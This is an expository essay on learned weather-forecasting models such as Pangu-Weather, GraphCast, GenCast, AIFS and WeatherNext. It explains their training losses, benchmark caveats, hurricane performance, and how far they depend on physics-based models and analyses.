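Pangu-Weather's loss uses absolute error instead of squared error, but this doesn't solve the problem because the best forecast is then the median. If the storm is equally likely to hit any one of three towns, each town has a two-in-three chance of calm, so the median wind is zero everywhere and the forecast shows no storm. Bi and colleagues warn that the smoother forecasts may understate extreme weather.

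Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast over several steps improved its scores at longer lead times but also encouraged more blurring, as one would expect, because more can happen in three days than in six hours. Blurring explains little of GraphCast's advantage over HRES on RMSE, however. When the team smoothed both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave each the lowest error, GraphCast still did better on 88% of the measures, compared with 90% before.

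Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast* that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low because it averages over possible outcomes. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the west or from the east, the average of the two is no wind, although every possible outcome is windy. A power company that relied on these forecasts would plan for too little wind energy.

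A blurred map also gives no probabilities. Researchers first tried to get them by running the networks as an ensemble, as ECMWF does with the IFS, but the runs stayed too close together because each one still moved towards the average.

### GenCast and diffusion

GenCast, Google DeepMind's next model, generates one possible future at a time. It uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. In training, the computer adds random noise to the real next state, and the network learns to remove it, guided by the two previous states. To make a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise and refines it into a weather map over many passes.

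In the two-town example, the first passes give a faint mixture of both storms. The noise makes one storm slightly stronger, and each pass increases the difference until there is a full storm in one town. With different noise, the storm may end up in the other town. If the network has learned well, about half of the runs will put the storm in each town, so fifty runs give a probability as well as fifty sharp maps.

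Price and colleagues compared GenCast and GraphCast on Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GenCast's individual forecasts were sharp even 15 days ahead. The average of fifty of them was blurred and looked much like GraphCast's single forecast, which supports the explanation above.

GenCast keeps GraphCast's mesh but advances 12 hours per step, so a 15-day forecast takes 30 steps. Because each step requires many passes through the network, one forecast takes about eight minutes on a single chip. That is very fast compared with a physics-based ensemble but slow for a learned model.

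### A score for probabilities

ECMWF and Google then found a cheaper solution, which was to change the loss. The new loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which meteorologists already used to judge ensembles. For one quantity at one place, such as tomorrow's temperature in Paris, it is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, and y is the value that occurs. The term 1[z ≥ y] is 0 when z is below y and 1 otherwise, which is what F would be if the forecaster had known y in advance. The score measures the gap between F and this term, so lower is better. On average, forecasters get their best score by giving the probabilities they believe.

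For an ensemble of N forecasts x₁ to x_N, the integral equals

(1/N) Σₙ |xₙ − y| − (1/2N²) Σₙ Σₘ |xₙ − xₘ|.

The first term is the average distance from the forecasts to the truth. The second improves the score the more the forecasts differ from each other. With a single forecast, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error.

For small ensembles the formula gives too little credit for differences, because it also compares each forecast with itself. A corrected version, the fair CRPS, replaces N² by N(N − 1). With two forecasts it becomes

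½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

In town A, the wind will be 0 or 20 with equal probability. If both forecasts are 10, the score is always 10 − 0 = 10. If a network instead draws each forecast at random from 0 and 20, the score is 0 when at least one forecast is right and 20 when both are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is 5, so the sharp forecasts now beat the blurred ones.

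Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, applied this to AIFS, ECMWF's learned forecaster, whose first version had used squared error. They noticed that if x₁ is exactly right, the two terms of the fair score cancel, whatever x₂ is. They fixed this by mixing in 5% of the ordinary score, so that a stray forecast always worsens the score a little.

Each run of AIFS receives its own random numbers at every step so that the forecasts vary. During training, the network produces two or four forecasts from the same starting conditions, and the computer scores them together. Ten days into a forecast, the version trained on squared error had lost fine detail in the wind, while single forecasts from the new version showed no visible blurring. The new network has 229 million parameters, and its finer-grained version took about seven days to train on 128 Nvidia H100 chips.

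Lang and colleagues also changed how AIFS combines the network's output with the current state. GraphCast's network predicts a change that is added to the current state, so to move a storm it has to add the storm in the new place and cancel it exactly in the old one. Any mismatch leaves an error that later steps build on. AIFS first smooths the current state to a resolution of about 300 km, which removes small features, and the network then generates them from scratch.

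The CRPS also has a weakness, because the loss applies it to each place separately. Suppose one forecast has storms in both towns and another has none. Each town still has a 50% chance of a storm, so this pair scores as well as a pair with the storm in A in one forecast and in B in the other, even though two storms at once cannot happen. The model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), which Google runs as WeatherNext 2, addresses this by drawing only 32 random numbers for each step and using the same 32 across the globe. Each step produces about 87 million values, and with only 32 random numbers to vary them, the network can hardly change one town's weather without changing the other's to match. This encourages consistent maps but does not guarantee them.

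WeatherNext 2 consists of four networks of about 180 million parameters each, with each producing a quarter of the ensemble. The random numbers represent the weather's unpredictability, and the differences between the networks represent uncertainty about which network is right. Each step needs only one pass, so a 15-day forecast takes just under a minute. That is eight times faster than GenCast, even though its networks are larger and its steps half as long.

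### The models in use now

By late 2026, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were mainly of historical interest. ECMWF runs a 51-member AIFS ensemble, whose second version went into service in May 2026, and Google runs WeatherNext 3. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) keeps the CRPS and general design of WeatherNext 2 but uses a larger network and changes the inputs and outputs. Besides two analyses, the model takes in the twelve most recent hourly satellite images. The newest image is about an hour old and the newest analysis is at least five hours older, so Google can start a new forecast every hour. Surface forecasts have a grid spacing of about 11 km, compared with 28 km for GraphCast.

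The larger network learned to spread its forecasts too narrowly, a new problem that arose because a network predicts its training data better than new weather. WeatherNext 3 compensates by switching off a random part of the network, which changes for each forecast and each step. Some blurring also remains, and Google's *Benefits and limitations* lists it as a limitation of the WeatherNext models.

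WeatherNext 3 also learns directly from weather stations, ships and buoys, and can forecast the temperature at any point on Earth. At first, these forecasts had large biases in places with few instruments, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp and colleagues reduced these biases by adding 2,000 imaginary stations at random locations to every hour of training data, with values from ERA5 and ECMWF's physics-based system.

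## What did the learned models beat, and by how much?

GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 targets when tested on weather from 2018, which the network had not seen in training (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). The targets were 69 quantities (five variables at each of 13 heights, and four at the surface), each checked at 20 lead times, every 12 hours out to ten days.

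This percentage measures how often GraphCast won, but not by how much. The usual headline measure is geopotential at 500 hectopascals, which shows the large-scale pattern of high and low pressure. On this measure, GraphCast's error was roughly 7% to 14% lower than that of HRES. HRES did best in the stratosphere. GraphCast's share of wins rises to 96.9% without the 50-hectopascal level, and to 99.7% without the 100-hectopascal level as well. Only 80 of the 1,380 targets concern the surface, where people live. The targets also overlap a good deal, since a forecast that misplaces a storm at one height will usually misplace it at the next.

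Pangu-Weather's test also used data from 2018, with lead times of up to seven days. Bi and colleagues found that the model beat ECMWF's operational forecast on every variable they compared, typically with an RMSE about 10% lower. For the five-day forecast of geopotential at 500 hectopascals, Pangu-Weather's RMSE was 296.7 m²/s² and ECMWF's was 333.7 m²/s², equivalent to about 30 and 34 metres in the height of that pressure level.

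Bi and colleagues also found that Pangu-Weather was usually 10 to 15 hours ahead of ECMWF, so its 120-hour forecast was about as good as ECMWF's forecast for 105 to 110 hours. For humidity, the gain was more than a day. Physics-based forecasts had been improving by about one day per decade, so a gain of 10 to 15 hours would have taken them four to six years. GraphCast then beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Lam and colleagues could compare.

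Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, compared GenCast with a harder baseline, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For each start date in 2019, they compared 50 GenCast forecasts with the ensemble's 50, using the CRPS to score 44 quantities at 30 lead times, out to 15 days. GenCast was significantly better on 97.2% of the 1,320 combinations of quantity and lead time. Its largest gains, of 10% to 30%, were often in forecasts up to three to five days ahead.

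An ensemble can score well on average and still be overconfident, so Price and colleagues also compared the spread of GenCast's forecasts with the size of its errors. The ratio was just under 1, which is nearly ideal and similar to the physics-based ensemble's. The comparison used ECMWF's 2019 ensemble, which ran on a grid of about 20 km. ECMWF has since refined the grid to 9 km, so GenCast's margin over the current version may be smaller.

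### What the scores leave out

Nobody knows the true temperature at every point of the globe, so each comparison needs a substitute for the truth. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own operational analyses. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, which presents a hybrid of physics and learning, follows the same practice and explains that the two records have different biases. If ERA5 were half a degree warmer over some desert than the operational analysis, scoring HRES against ERA5 would give it a half-degree error there at the start of its forecast. Bi and colleagues scored both sides against ERA5, which probably accounts for part of Pangu-Weather's advantage at short lead times.

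Scoring the two models against separate reference datasets is fairer, but it means their scores come from different tests. ERA5 comes from a 2016 version of ECMWF's system with a coarser grid, so its maps are smoother than the operational ones and may be easier to match.

The starting data can also give one side an advantage. ERA5's analysis for noon uses observations made up to nine hours later, while the HRES analysis used only those made up to three hours later. Lam and colleagues therefore started GraphCast at 6 in the morning and 6 in the evening, when ERA5 also uses only three hours of later observations. HRES forecasts from those hours stopped after 3.75 days, so for longer lead times they had to use the HRES runs from noon and midnight.

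Even with matched windows, a test that starts from ERA5 forecasts past weather using data prepared after the event. Bi and colleagues acknowledged that real forecasts start from different data and that Pangu-Weather's performance with that data needed more study.

Differences in resolution also favour the learned models. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast and HRES on GraphCast's 28 km grid, so a narrow band of storms that HRES places correctly on its own 9 km grid adds little to its score. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* compared models on a 1.5-degree grid, whose cells are about 170 km wide at the equator and too large to resolve a thunderstorm.

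Rain is missing from all three headline results. Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast it. Lam and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall has known biases, and Price and colleagues left it out of their main results for a similar reason. The scores therefore cover the large-scale pattern of the atmosphere very well but rather badly cover much of the weather people notice.

Later models have answered some of these objections. GenCast and the models trained on the CRPS largely removed the blurring. Alet and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 in the operational setting instead of starting it from ERA5. Resolution has also improved, and Rasp and colleagues scored WeatherNext 3's surface forecasts in real time on a grid of about 11 km, against the second version of ECMWF's AIFS ensemble. They had to interpolate the AIFS forecasts from a coarser grid, so the resolution mismatch is now between two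 learned models. The evidence remains weakest for rain and local storms.

The learned models' advantage seems to extend to extremes that don't break records. GraphCast identified the hottest 2% of conditions better than HRES five and ten days ahead, though HRES was better at 12 hours. GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble even for temperatures and winds in the top 0.01% of the local climate. Zhang and colleagues found that record-breaking weather is an exception.

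### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF has run AIFS operationally since 2025, alongside the IFS. NOAA, the US agency that includes the National Weather Service, introduced three systems in December 2025. The first, AIGFS, produces a single forecast and is the learned counterpart of NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS). NOAA made it by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025).

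AIGFS takes about 40 minutes to forecast 16 days and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the GFS, TechSpot reports. That is a ratio of about 330 to 1, far below the 600,000 to 1 in ECMWF's slides for HRES. Such ratios presumably depend a lot on the hardware and on what each centre counts. NOAA's Daryl Kleist noted that the agency's figures exclude the energy used in training. Training uses a lot of energy, but a centre does it once per model rather than for every forecast.

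The second system, AIGEFS, is an ensemble of 31 learned forecasts. According to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, it has comparable skill to NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS, and uses 9% of the computing resources. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that, according to NOAA, early results show AIGEFS extending useful skill by 18 to 24 hours. Both descriptions can be true only if the extra hours apply to some measures of skill but not others.

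NOAA's third system, HGEFS, simply pools the forecasts from AIGEFS and GEFS. It consistently did better than either ensemble alone, according to Unofficial Networks (2025). This can happen even when one ensemble is clearly worse. If two forecasts have typical errors a and b, and r is the correlation between the errors, their average has a typical error of

½ √(a² + b² + 2rab).

Suppose the learned forecast has an error of 1, the physics-based one has an error of 1.2, and their errors have a correlation r of 0.5. Averaging the two gives an error of 0.95, about 5% less than the learned forecast alone, because the two kinds of model make partly different mistakes. Doubling a well-calibrated ensemble from 31 forecasts to 62 also helps, but it lowers the squared error of its average by less than 2%.

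HGEFS is evidence that physics-based models are still useful alongside learned ones, at least for NOAA. GEFS would add less to a stronger learned ensemble such as WeatherNext 3, so the result may not hold there.

Outsiders no longer have to rely on the developers' own comparisons. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* is a public ranking of learned and physics-based models. The company adds new scores every day and publishes the tools behind the ranking.

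### Hurricanes: track and intensity

Meteorologists judge a hurricane forecast mainly on the storm's track and intensity, which usually means its strongest sustained wind. Large air currents steer the storm, and a global model can represent them on a coarse grid. Intensity depends on the storm's compact core, which a 28 km grid barely resolves. Forecasters therefore used global models for track and specialized high-resolution models for intensity.

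The first learned models predicted storm tracks well. For 88 named storms in 2018, Pangu-Weather's average position error was 120 km three days ahead, compared with 162 km for HRES. Five days ahead, the errors were 196 km and 272 km. Bi and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat unfair" because Pangu-Weather's forecasts started from ERA5. GraphCast also predicted tracks better than HRES for storms from 2018 to 2021, and the difference was statistically significant between 18 hours and 4.75 days ahead.

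Lam and colleagues counted only the storms that both models detected. This compares the models on the same cases, but it doesn't penalize a model for losing a weak storm altogether. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) avoids this problem by replacing each missing forecast with one in which the storm stays as it was at the start.

AIFS, however, forecast tropical cyclone intensity poorly. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that its single-forecast version underestimated peak winds by an average of almost 29 knots (54 km/h) in the 2025 season. The paper attributes this to the coarse grid and the training method, which favours smooth forecasts. In storms that intensified rapidly (a rise in peak wind of at least 30 knots in 24 hours), the typical error was about 70 knots,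 more than the difference between a weak hurricane and a Category 4.

The correction is a second learned system, AIFS-TC, which uses each AIFS forecast to predict that forecast's error. It learned from storms from 2016 to 2024 and was tested on storms from 2025. The average bias fell to about 2 knots and the average error to about 11 knots, roughly a third of what it had been. This put AIFS-TC level with Google DeepMind's cyclone model. *AIFS-TC* (2026), the technical paper, reports that an AI agent implemented and trained the system to a scientist's specification.

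For rapid intensification, AIFS-TC still had an average error of more than 20 knots, as did Google DeepMind's model and the official US forecasts. Almost all of the error came from forecasting winds that were too weak.

Google DeepMind trained WeatherNext Cyclones on global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 storms from IBTrACS, an archive of the best estimates of each storm's position and strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's forecasts of track, intensity and wind extent gained more than a day of lead time on average, so its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

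The model does this on a 28 km grid, and its developers say it is still unclear how. It probably succeeds partly because it learned peak winds directly from the storm records, so they don't have to be derived from its own coarse map. The result surprised specialists and, whatever the explanation, weakens the old assumption that good intensity forecasts need a detailed simulation of the storm's core.

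### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. That October, the model helped the NHC predict that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica. In charts by the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy, which Gizmodo reproduced, the physics-based GFS did worst on both track and intensity over the season's 13 named Atlantic storms. Google DeepMind's model had a smaller track error than the NHC's own forecasters at most lead times.

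It did so again in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. The model's five-day track error was as much as 30% lower than the NHC's. Its intensity forecasts compared well with those from HAFS, NOAA's high-resolution physics-based hurricane models, but were only about as accurate as the NHC's. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, which combines the leading models and corrects their biases as the season goes on.

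The model's forecasts can also swing from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, they shifted erratically at first, even though their average track error was the lowest. NHC forecasters adjust their forecasts more gradually, accepting a small loss of accuracy, because officials cannot order and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

The clearest contrast between the two kinds of model came from Hurricane Isaias, which made landfall at Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab, which scored each ensemble's track forecasts with the fair energy score. This score works like the fair CRPS but uses distances between positions on the map instead of differences between single values. Google DeepMind's models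 came first, followed by ECMWF's and NOAA's learned ensembles, and the two centres' physics-based ensembles came well behind.

The physics-based ensembles predicted that Isaias would make landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, and their track errors were more than double their five-year average. Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead. But NHC director Michael Brennan told NPR that the centre's blended forecast was better on intensity (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The season's averages are better evidence, because Isaias is a single storm and all the runs of one ensemble can go wrong together.

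Some of these evaluators have worked with the developers. Google DeepMind lists James Franklin and HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, as co-authors on its *Nature* paper about the model. This makes an independent test more valuable, but it is no great reason to distrust the figures, because anyone can check a track error against where the storm went.

A University at Albany team tested Google's WeatherNext Cyclones on 385 tropical cyclones worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026 and published the results in *Geophysical Research Letters*. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, in *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), reports that the model was more accurate overall than NOAA's hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days. Beyond one day, it was about as good as professional forecasters. It was at least as reliable as existing tools at predicting rapid intensification, and gave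 fewer false alarms.

The team also found three weaknesses. The model tends to underestimate a storm's peak strength, its accuracy varies between ocean basins, and the range of outcomes it gives is too narrow.

The narrow range matters most to people who plan for the worst case. Suppose a model's wind forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 15 knots, but its ensemble implies only 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ensemble gives a chance of about 1 in 740 that the wind will exceed the central forecast by 30 knots. The real chance is about 1 in 44, so the model understates this risk by a factor of 17, even if its average forecast is excellent.

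Google DeepMind raised its ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000 in 2026. This shows the model's range of possible outcomes in more detail but does not widen it, so the range is still too narrow. WeatherNext 3 is slightly more accurate on track and intensity than WeatherNext 2, but Rasp and colleagues found that its range for intensity was generally even narrower.

Forecasts that underestimate storm intensity may be easier to fix. *DaYu-TC* (2026) presents a learned global model with a finer regional model inside it. For 16 typhoons from 2023, its three-day forecasts had 26% less error in central pressure and 12% less in peak wind than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. The advantage in wind held only from two to four days ahead, and 16 storms are a small sample.

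The evidence so far supports the second premise of the weather argument for large-scale weather and hurricane tracks. For hurricane intensity, the best learned models have matched or beaten the physics-based ones, but a blend of models is still better than any one of them.

### What centres still use physics-based models for

Such blends are one reason centres keep their physics-based models. NHC forecasters use several models of both kinds, and Brennan says each storm poses different problems. NOAA's hybrid ensemble needs GEFS for half its forecasts.

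Physics-based models also provide detail. HRES gives hourly output on a 9 km grid, and national weather services run finer models over their own territory, where thunderstorms and mountain valleys matter more than the global pattern. Physics-based models are also the safer choice for unprecedented weather.

Some forecasters want to trace, from cause to effect, how a model reached its forecast. McNoldy told NPR that relying on Google DeepMind's model "makes us a little uncomfortable", because meteorologists like to know why a forecast is right. Michael Lowry, who has advised the NHC, added that they can't tell why it might be wrong either. When a physics-based model weakens a storm, a forecaster can at least look in the simulation for dry air or a cool patch of sea, and then check whether it is really there.

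The most basic use of ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, is to help make the analysis from which AIFS starts its forecast. The centre therefore could not switch off the IFS and keep AIFS running as it is.

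## Did the learned models do without physics?

AIFS learned to forecast from ERA5, which an older version of the IFS helped produce, and it starts each forecast from an analysis that depends on the current IFS. Physics-based models therefore supplied most of the data behind the learned models' success. This doesn't settle whether the networks themselves learned to represent physics. A network could learn only correlations from data produced with a physics-based model, or learn real dynamics from raw measurements.

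### What the physics-based models supplied

In slides from 2026, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues at ECMWF write that AIFS still has "a hard dependency on 4D-Var", the centre's data assimilation method. Google's WeatherNext 3 takes in raw satellite images, but it also depends on the IFS. Rasp and colleagues trained it on ERA5 data up to 2015 and on HRES data after that. When Google starts a forecast at 14:00, the newest available analysis is from 06:00, so the model's input includes HRES's two-hour forecast for 08:00.

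In data assimilation, the physics-based model keeps the variables consistent with one another and from place to place, and it carries information from each observation forward in time (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from Nature*). A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns from complete maps on which the winds fit the pressures, even though most of the globe had no weather balloon nearby.

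### How a student can beat its teacher

A network trained on a physics-based system's output can forecast better than the system itself because each analysis is a short forecast that observations have corrected. The network learns the step from one corrected state to the next, whereas a ten-day IFS forecast gets no corrections after it starts.

Suppose a physics-based model cools a region by 0.4 degrees too much in each step between analyses, and observations then remove four fifths of the accumulated error. The analyses settle at 0.1 degrees too cold, because the next step raises the error to 0.5 and the observations cut it back to 0.1. Since the error in the analyses is now constant, the change from one analysis to the next is exactly right. After ten steps without new observations, the physics-based forecast is 4.1 degrees too cold. A network that has perfectly learned the change from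 one analysis to the next is still 0.1 degrees too cold.

In general, if the model drifts by b in each step and observations remove a fraction K of the error, the error in the analyses settles at

b(1 − K)/K.

The network avoids the drift but inherits this remaining error, which is largest where observations are scarce and K is small. Rasp and colleagues note that analyses have known biases in rain and surface temperature. Real drift also varies with the weather, and a network can learn only the part it can predict from the current state.

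The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, calls learned forecasters "emulators" of physics-based models. The word is slightly misleading for models trained on analyses, because a true emulator of the IFS would learn from the IFS's own ten-day forecasts and copy their drift.

### Replacing the analysis

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, describe the growth of forecast errors with a formula:

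error after t days ≈ starting error × e^((λ + δ)t).

Here λ is the rate at which the atmosphere enlarges errors, and δ is the extra growth caused by faults in the forecasting model. Developers of learned forecasters have mostly worked on the growth rate and have left the starting error to physics-based data assimilation, which uses roughly 40% of ECMWF's operational computing.

HealDA, a network, replaces this stage. It takes 24 hours of observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and buoys, and produces a map of the atmosphere in under a second on one chip. It needs no physics-based forecast as a first guess, although Gupta and colleagues trained it to reproduce ERA5. They then started three existing learned forecasters from its maps without retraining them.

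Forecasts started from HealDA's maps lost less than a day of lead time compared with forecasts started from ERA5. Larger starting errors explain the size of the loss. For geopotential at 500 hectopascals, HealDA's maps differed from ERA5 by about 50 m²/s², while ECMWF's operational analyses differed by about 25. Gupta and colleagues say that forecast errors roughly double each day, so doubling the starting error should reduce lead time by about one day.

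Aardvark Weather replaces the whole sequence, from raw observations to local forecasts. Vaughan, Markou and colleagues describe it in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They quote an expert who thought at the start of 2024 that such systems were "probably many years in the future".

Aardvark has three networks. The first turns observations into a map of the current weather, the second moves the map forward a day at a time, and the third turns the maps into forecasts for individual weather stations. The observations come from stations, ships, balloons and several kinds of satellite instrument and amount to about 8% of what physics-based systems can use. Aardvark's grid is coarse, with points 1.41 degrees apart, or about 157 km at the equator.

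Vaughan and colleagues tested Aardvark on data from 2018. Its errors in surface temperature and pressure were lower than the American GFS's at all lead times, and close to HRES's at the longer ones. For wind near the ground, it became more accurate than GFS after five days and more accurate than HRES after seven. For geopotential at 500 hectopascals, it was worse than both up to eight days ahead.

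Aardvark's wins over HRES at longer lead times count for less than its other wins, because Vaughan and colleagues acknowledge that its forecasts blur at that range, and blurring lowers RMSE. Training relied heavily on ERA5 because satellite records are short. Vaughan and colleagues first trained the map-making network to reproduce ERA5, and the forecasting network to predict one ERA5 state from another. Aardvark can run without a physics-based model, but this training depended on one because ERA5 is produced with one.

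The same is true of Huracan, a later ensemble system. *Huracan* (2025) acknowledges that training on ERA5 passes on some of the physics-based model's biases. Gupta and colleagues report that Huracan's CRPS matched or beat that of ECMWF's ensemble on most measures, but they object to the scoring. Huracan's developers compared each system's forecasts with its own analyses, and Huracan's analyses are probably smoother, which makes them easier to match. Gupta and colleagues found that this choice shifted the results by up to a day of lead time.

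### Learning from observations alone

GraphDOP, built at ECMWF, removes the physics-based record from training as well. Alexe, Boucher and colleagues (2024) trained the network to predict the next twelve hours of observations from the previous twelve. Many of these observations are satellite measurements of radiation, which depend on temperature, moisture and cloud all at once. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual measurements, weighted by instrument. For longer forecasts, the network uses its predicted observations as the next input.

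GraphDOP can supply the temperatures and winds that users want because stations, balloons and aircraft measure them directly. It can predict what any of its instruments would record at any place and time, including places without one. It was trained on data from 2004 to 2021. ERA5 was used only to help discard grossly wrong readings from some conventional instruments.

The first version of GraphDOP did well near the ground. One day ahead, its temperature errors at weather stations were 15% lower than those of the IFS. Three to five days ahead, it was better than the IFS in the tropics but worse in the northern hemisphere. GraphDOP had an advantage in the comparison because it used about five more hours of observations. Alexe and colleagues note that statistical correction can improve the IFS's station forecasts by 10% to 15%, which would remove most of the gap. They judged GraphDOP's overall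 skill several days ahead to be "not yet close" to that of the best physics-based models.

A year later the gap was much smaller. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared an improved GraphDOP with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022, checking both against real measurements. In the upper air outside the tropics, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was better. For temperature near the ground, GraphDOP began with an error of 1.8 degrees against 2.4 for the IFS, and the two were equal on day four. For wind near the ground, GraphDOP was better for all ten days.

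GraphDOP's lead in wind at day ten probably overstates its skill, because its training still uses squared error, which encourages blurred forecasts. The test was also short, covering one summer month, and Boucher and colleagues report higher errors in winter.

The clearest win without physics-based data is over a much shorter range. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ObsCast, a Microsoft system that forecasts up to 18 hours ahead on a 5 km grid. One network learns to draw complete maps from satellites, radar and weather stations. Nobody has a true map to train it on, so Zhao and colleagues score it only at grid cells that contain stations. They then use its maps of past weather to train a second network, which makes the forecasts.

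Over the mainland United States, ObsCast had lower errors than NOAA's 3 km physics-based model for wind, humidity and temperature near the ground. The main exception was that ObsCast's temperature forecasts for stations were slightly worse more than 14 hours ahead. It also performed well at stations that Zhao and colleagues had kept out of training. It forecast rain better than NOAA's model for only the first four to eight hours. Along the Canadian border, its errors grew faster than those of NOAA's model because it has too little information about weather arriving from outside its area. For global forecasts, Zhao and colleagues say that models trained only on observations still perform significantly worse than operational physics-based systems.

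ECMWF is nevertheless preparing to use this approach in real time. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes its prototype, which runs every day and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations. The prototype is a version of AIFS trained on observations placed on a grid. Before each forecast, it processes the latest 30 hours of data in five six-hour windows, so it uses more of the weather's recent history than GraphDOP did. One version has a grid spacing of about 100 km and another about 30 km.

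Even this prototype may depend partly on physics-based models. Its inputs include wind estimates based on the movement of clouds in satellite images. Alexe and colleagues had left such estimates out of GraphDOP because working out the height of the clouds usually requires a physics-based forecast.

The observation-trained AIFS can also reconstruct past weather. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that ECMWF used it to produce a record of 1981 to 2022 in one working day, on a grid of about 112 km. Errors in upper-level winds were close to those of ERA5 at a similar resolution, but the record was too humid in dry regions and its hurricanes were too weak. ECMWF still regards physics-based reanalysis as the foundation for training AI. It has begun producing ERA5's successor, ERA6, and expects to publish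 the first part in late 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

### What it would mean if they drew level

The evidence so far supports the claim that once an explicit model has helped turn scattered measurements into a complete record, a network can learn from that record to forecast better than the explicit model can. The weather argument needs a broader claim. Anyone extending the result to biology or institutions has to explain where such a record would come from, because a field without a good explicit model has no equivalent of the IFS, which was used to produce ERA5.

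If models trained only on observations matched the best physics-based forecasts a week ahead, this objection would largely disappear. Networks would have learned the weather from instruments, and the argument would no longer depend on seventy years of explicit modelling. The result would still depend heavily on instrument data, which few other subjects have on a similar scale. ECMWF's data assimilation takes in more than 20 million observations every twelve hours.

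The present gap is an unreliable defence of explicit models, because in about a year GraphDOP went from clearly behind the IFS to level with it for the first day or so of the forecast, using only some of the available observations. But matching the IFS would no longer make such a model the best forecaster, because learned models that start from physics-based analyses have moved further ahead.

### Do the networks behave like the atmosphere?

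A network can be accurate without representing physics, so researchers have also looked directly for physical behaviour. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather with four experiments that meteorologists had long used on physics-based models. They began with an average state of the atmosphere, held it steady, added a disturbance in one place and watched how the effects spread.

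In one experiment, Hakim and Masanam added a constant source of heat in the tropics. Pangu-Weather has no heating term to change, so they altered the network's output. Theory predicts a particular pattern of winds and pressure around such a source, and large waves that travel towards the poles. Pangu-Weather produced both. They concluded that the model "encodes realistic physics in all experiments".

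These tests are fairly strong evidence that the network does more than replay past weather. The real atmosphere is never in its average state, so the training data contained no example to copy. But the data did contain many episodes of unusual tropical heating, and the network may have learned what usually follows them. The tests also show only that the response has the right form in the cases tested.

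Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, found that ordinary Pangu-Weather forecasts lacked the physical consistency of physics-based forecasts. One weakness was the balance between wind and pressure.

Away from the equator, the force from differences in pressure nearly cancels the effect of the earth's rotation on moving air. If Φ is the geopotential, u the wind from the west and v the wind from the south, then approximately

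∂Φ/∂x = f v and ∂Φ/∂y = −f u,

where x runs east, y runs north, and f depends only on the earth's rotation and the latitude. At 45 degrees north, f is about 0.000103 per second. A west wind of 20 metres per second should therefore go with a pressure surface that slopes down by about 210 metres over 1,000 km to the north. If a forecast has the wind without the slope, the two cannot both be right, except briefly or where other forces matter.

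The equations can also test a network that has never seen a physics-based record. Multiplying the first by v and the second by −u, then adding them, gives

f = (v ∂Φ/∂x − u ∂Φ/∂y) / (u² + v²).

Researchers at ECMWF used this formula to calculate f from a model trained only on observations, to compare it with the true value. Meteorological Technology International reports that the observation-trained AIFS had learned consistent relations between wind and geopotential, and that ECMWF's checks included the effect of the earth's rotation. This is better evidence of learned physics than the same result from Pangu-Weather would be, because Pangu-Weather was trained on ERA5, where the IFS had already made the winds and pressures consistent. The observation-trained model had to learn the relation from measurements.

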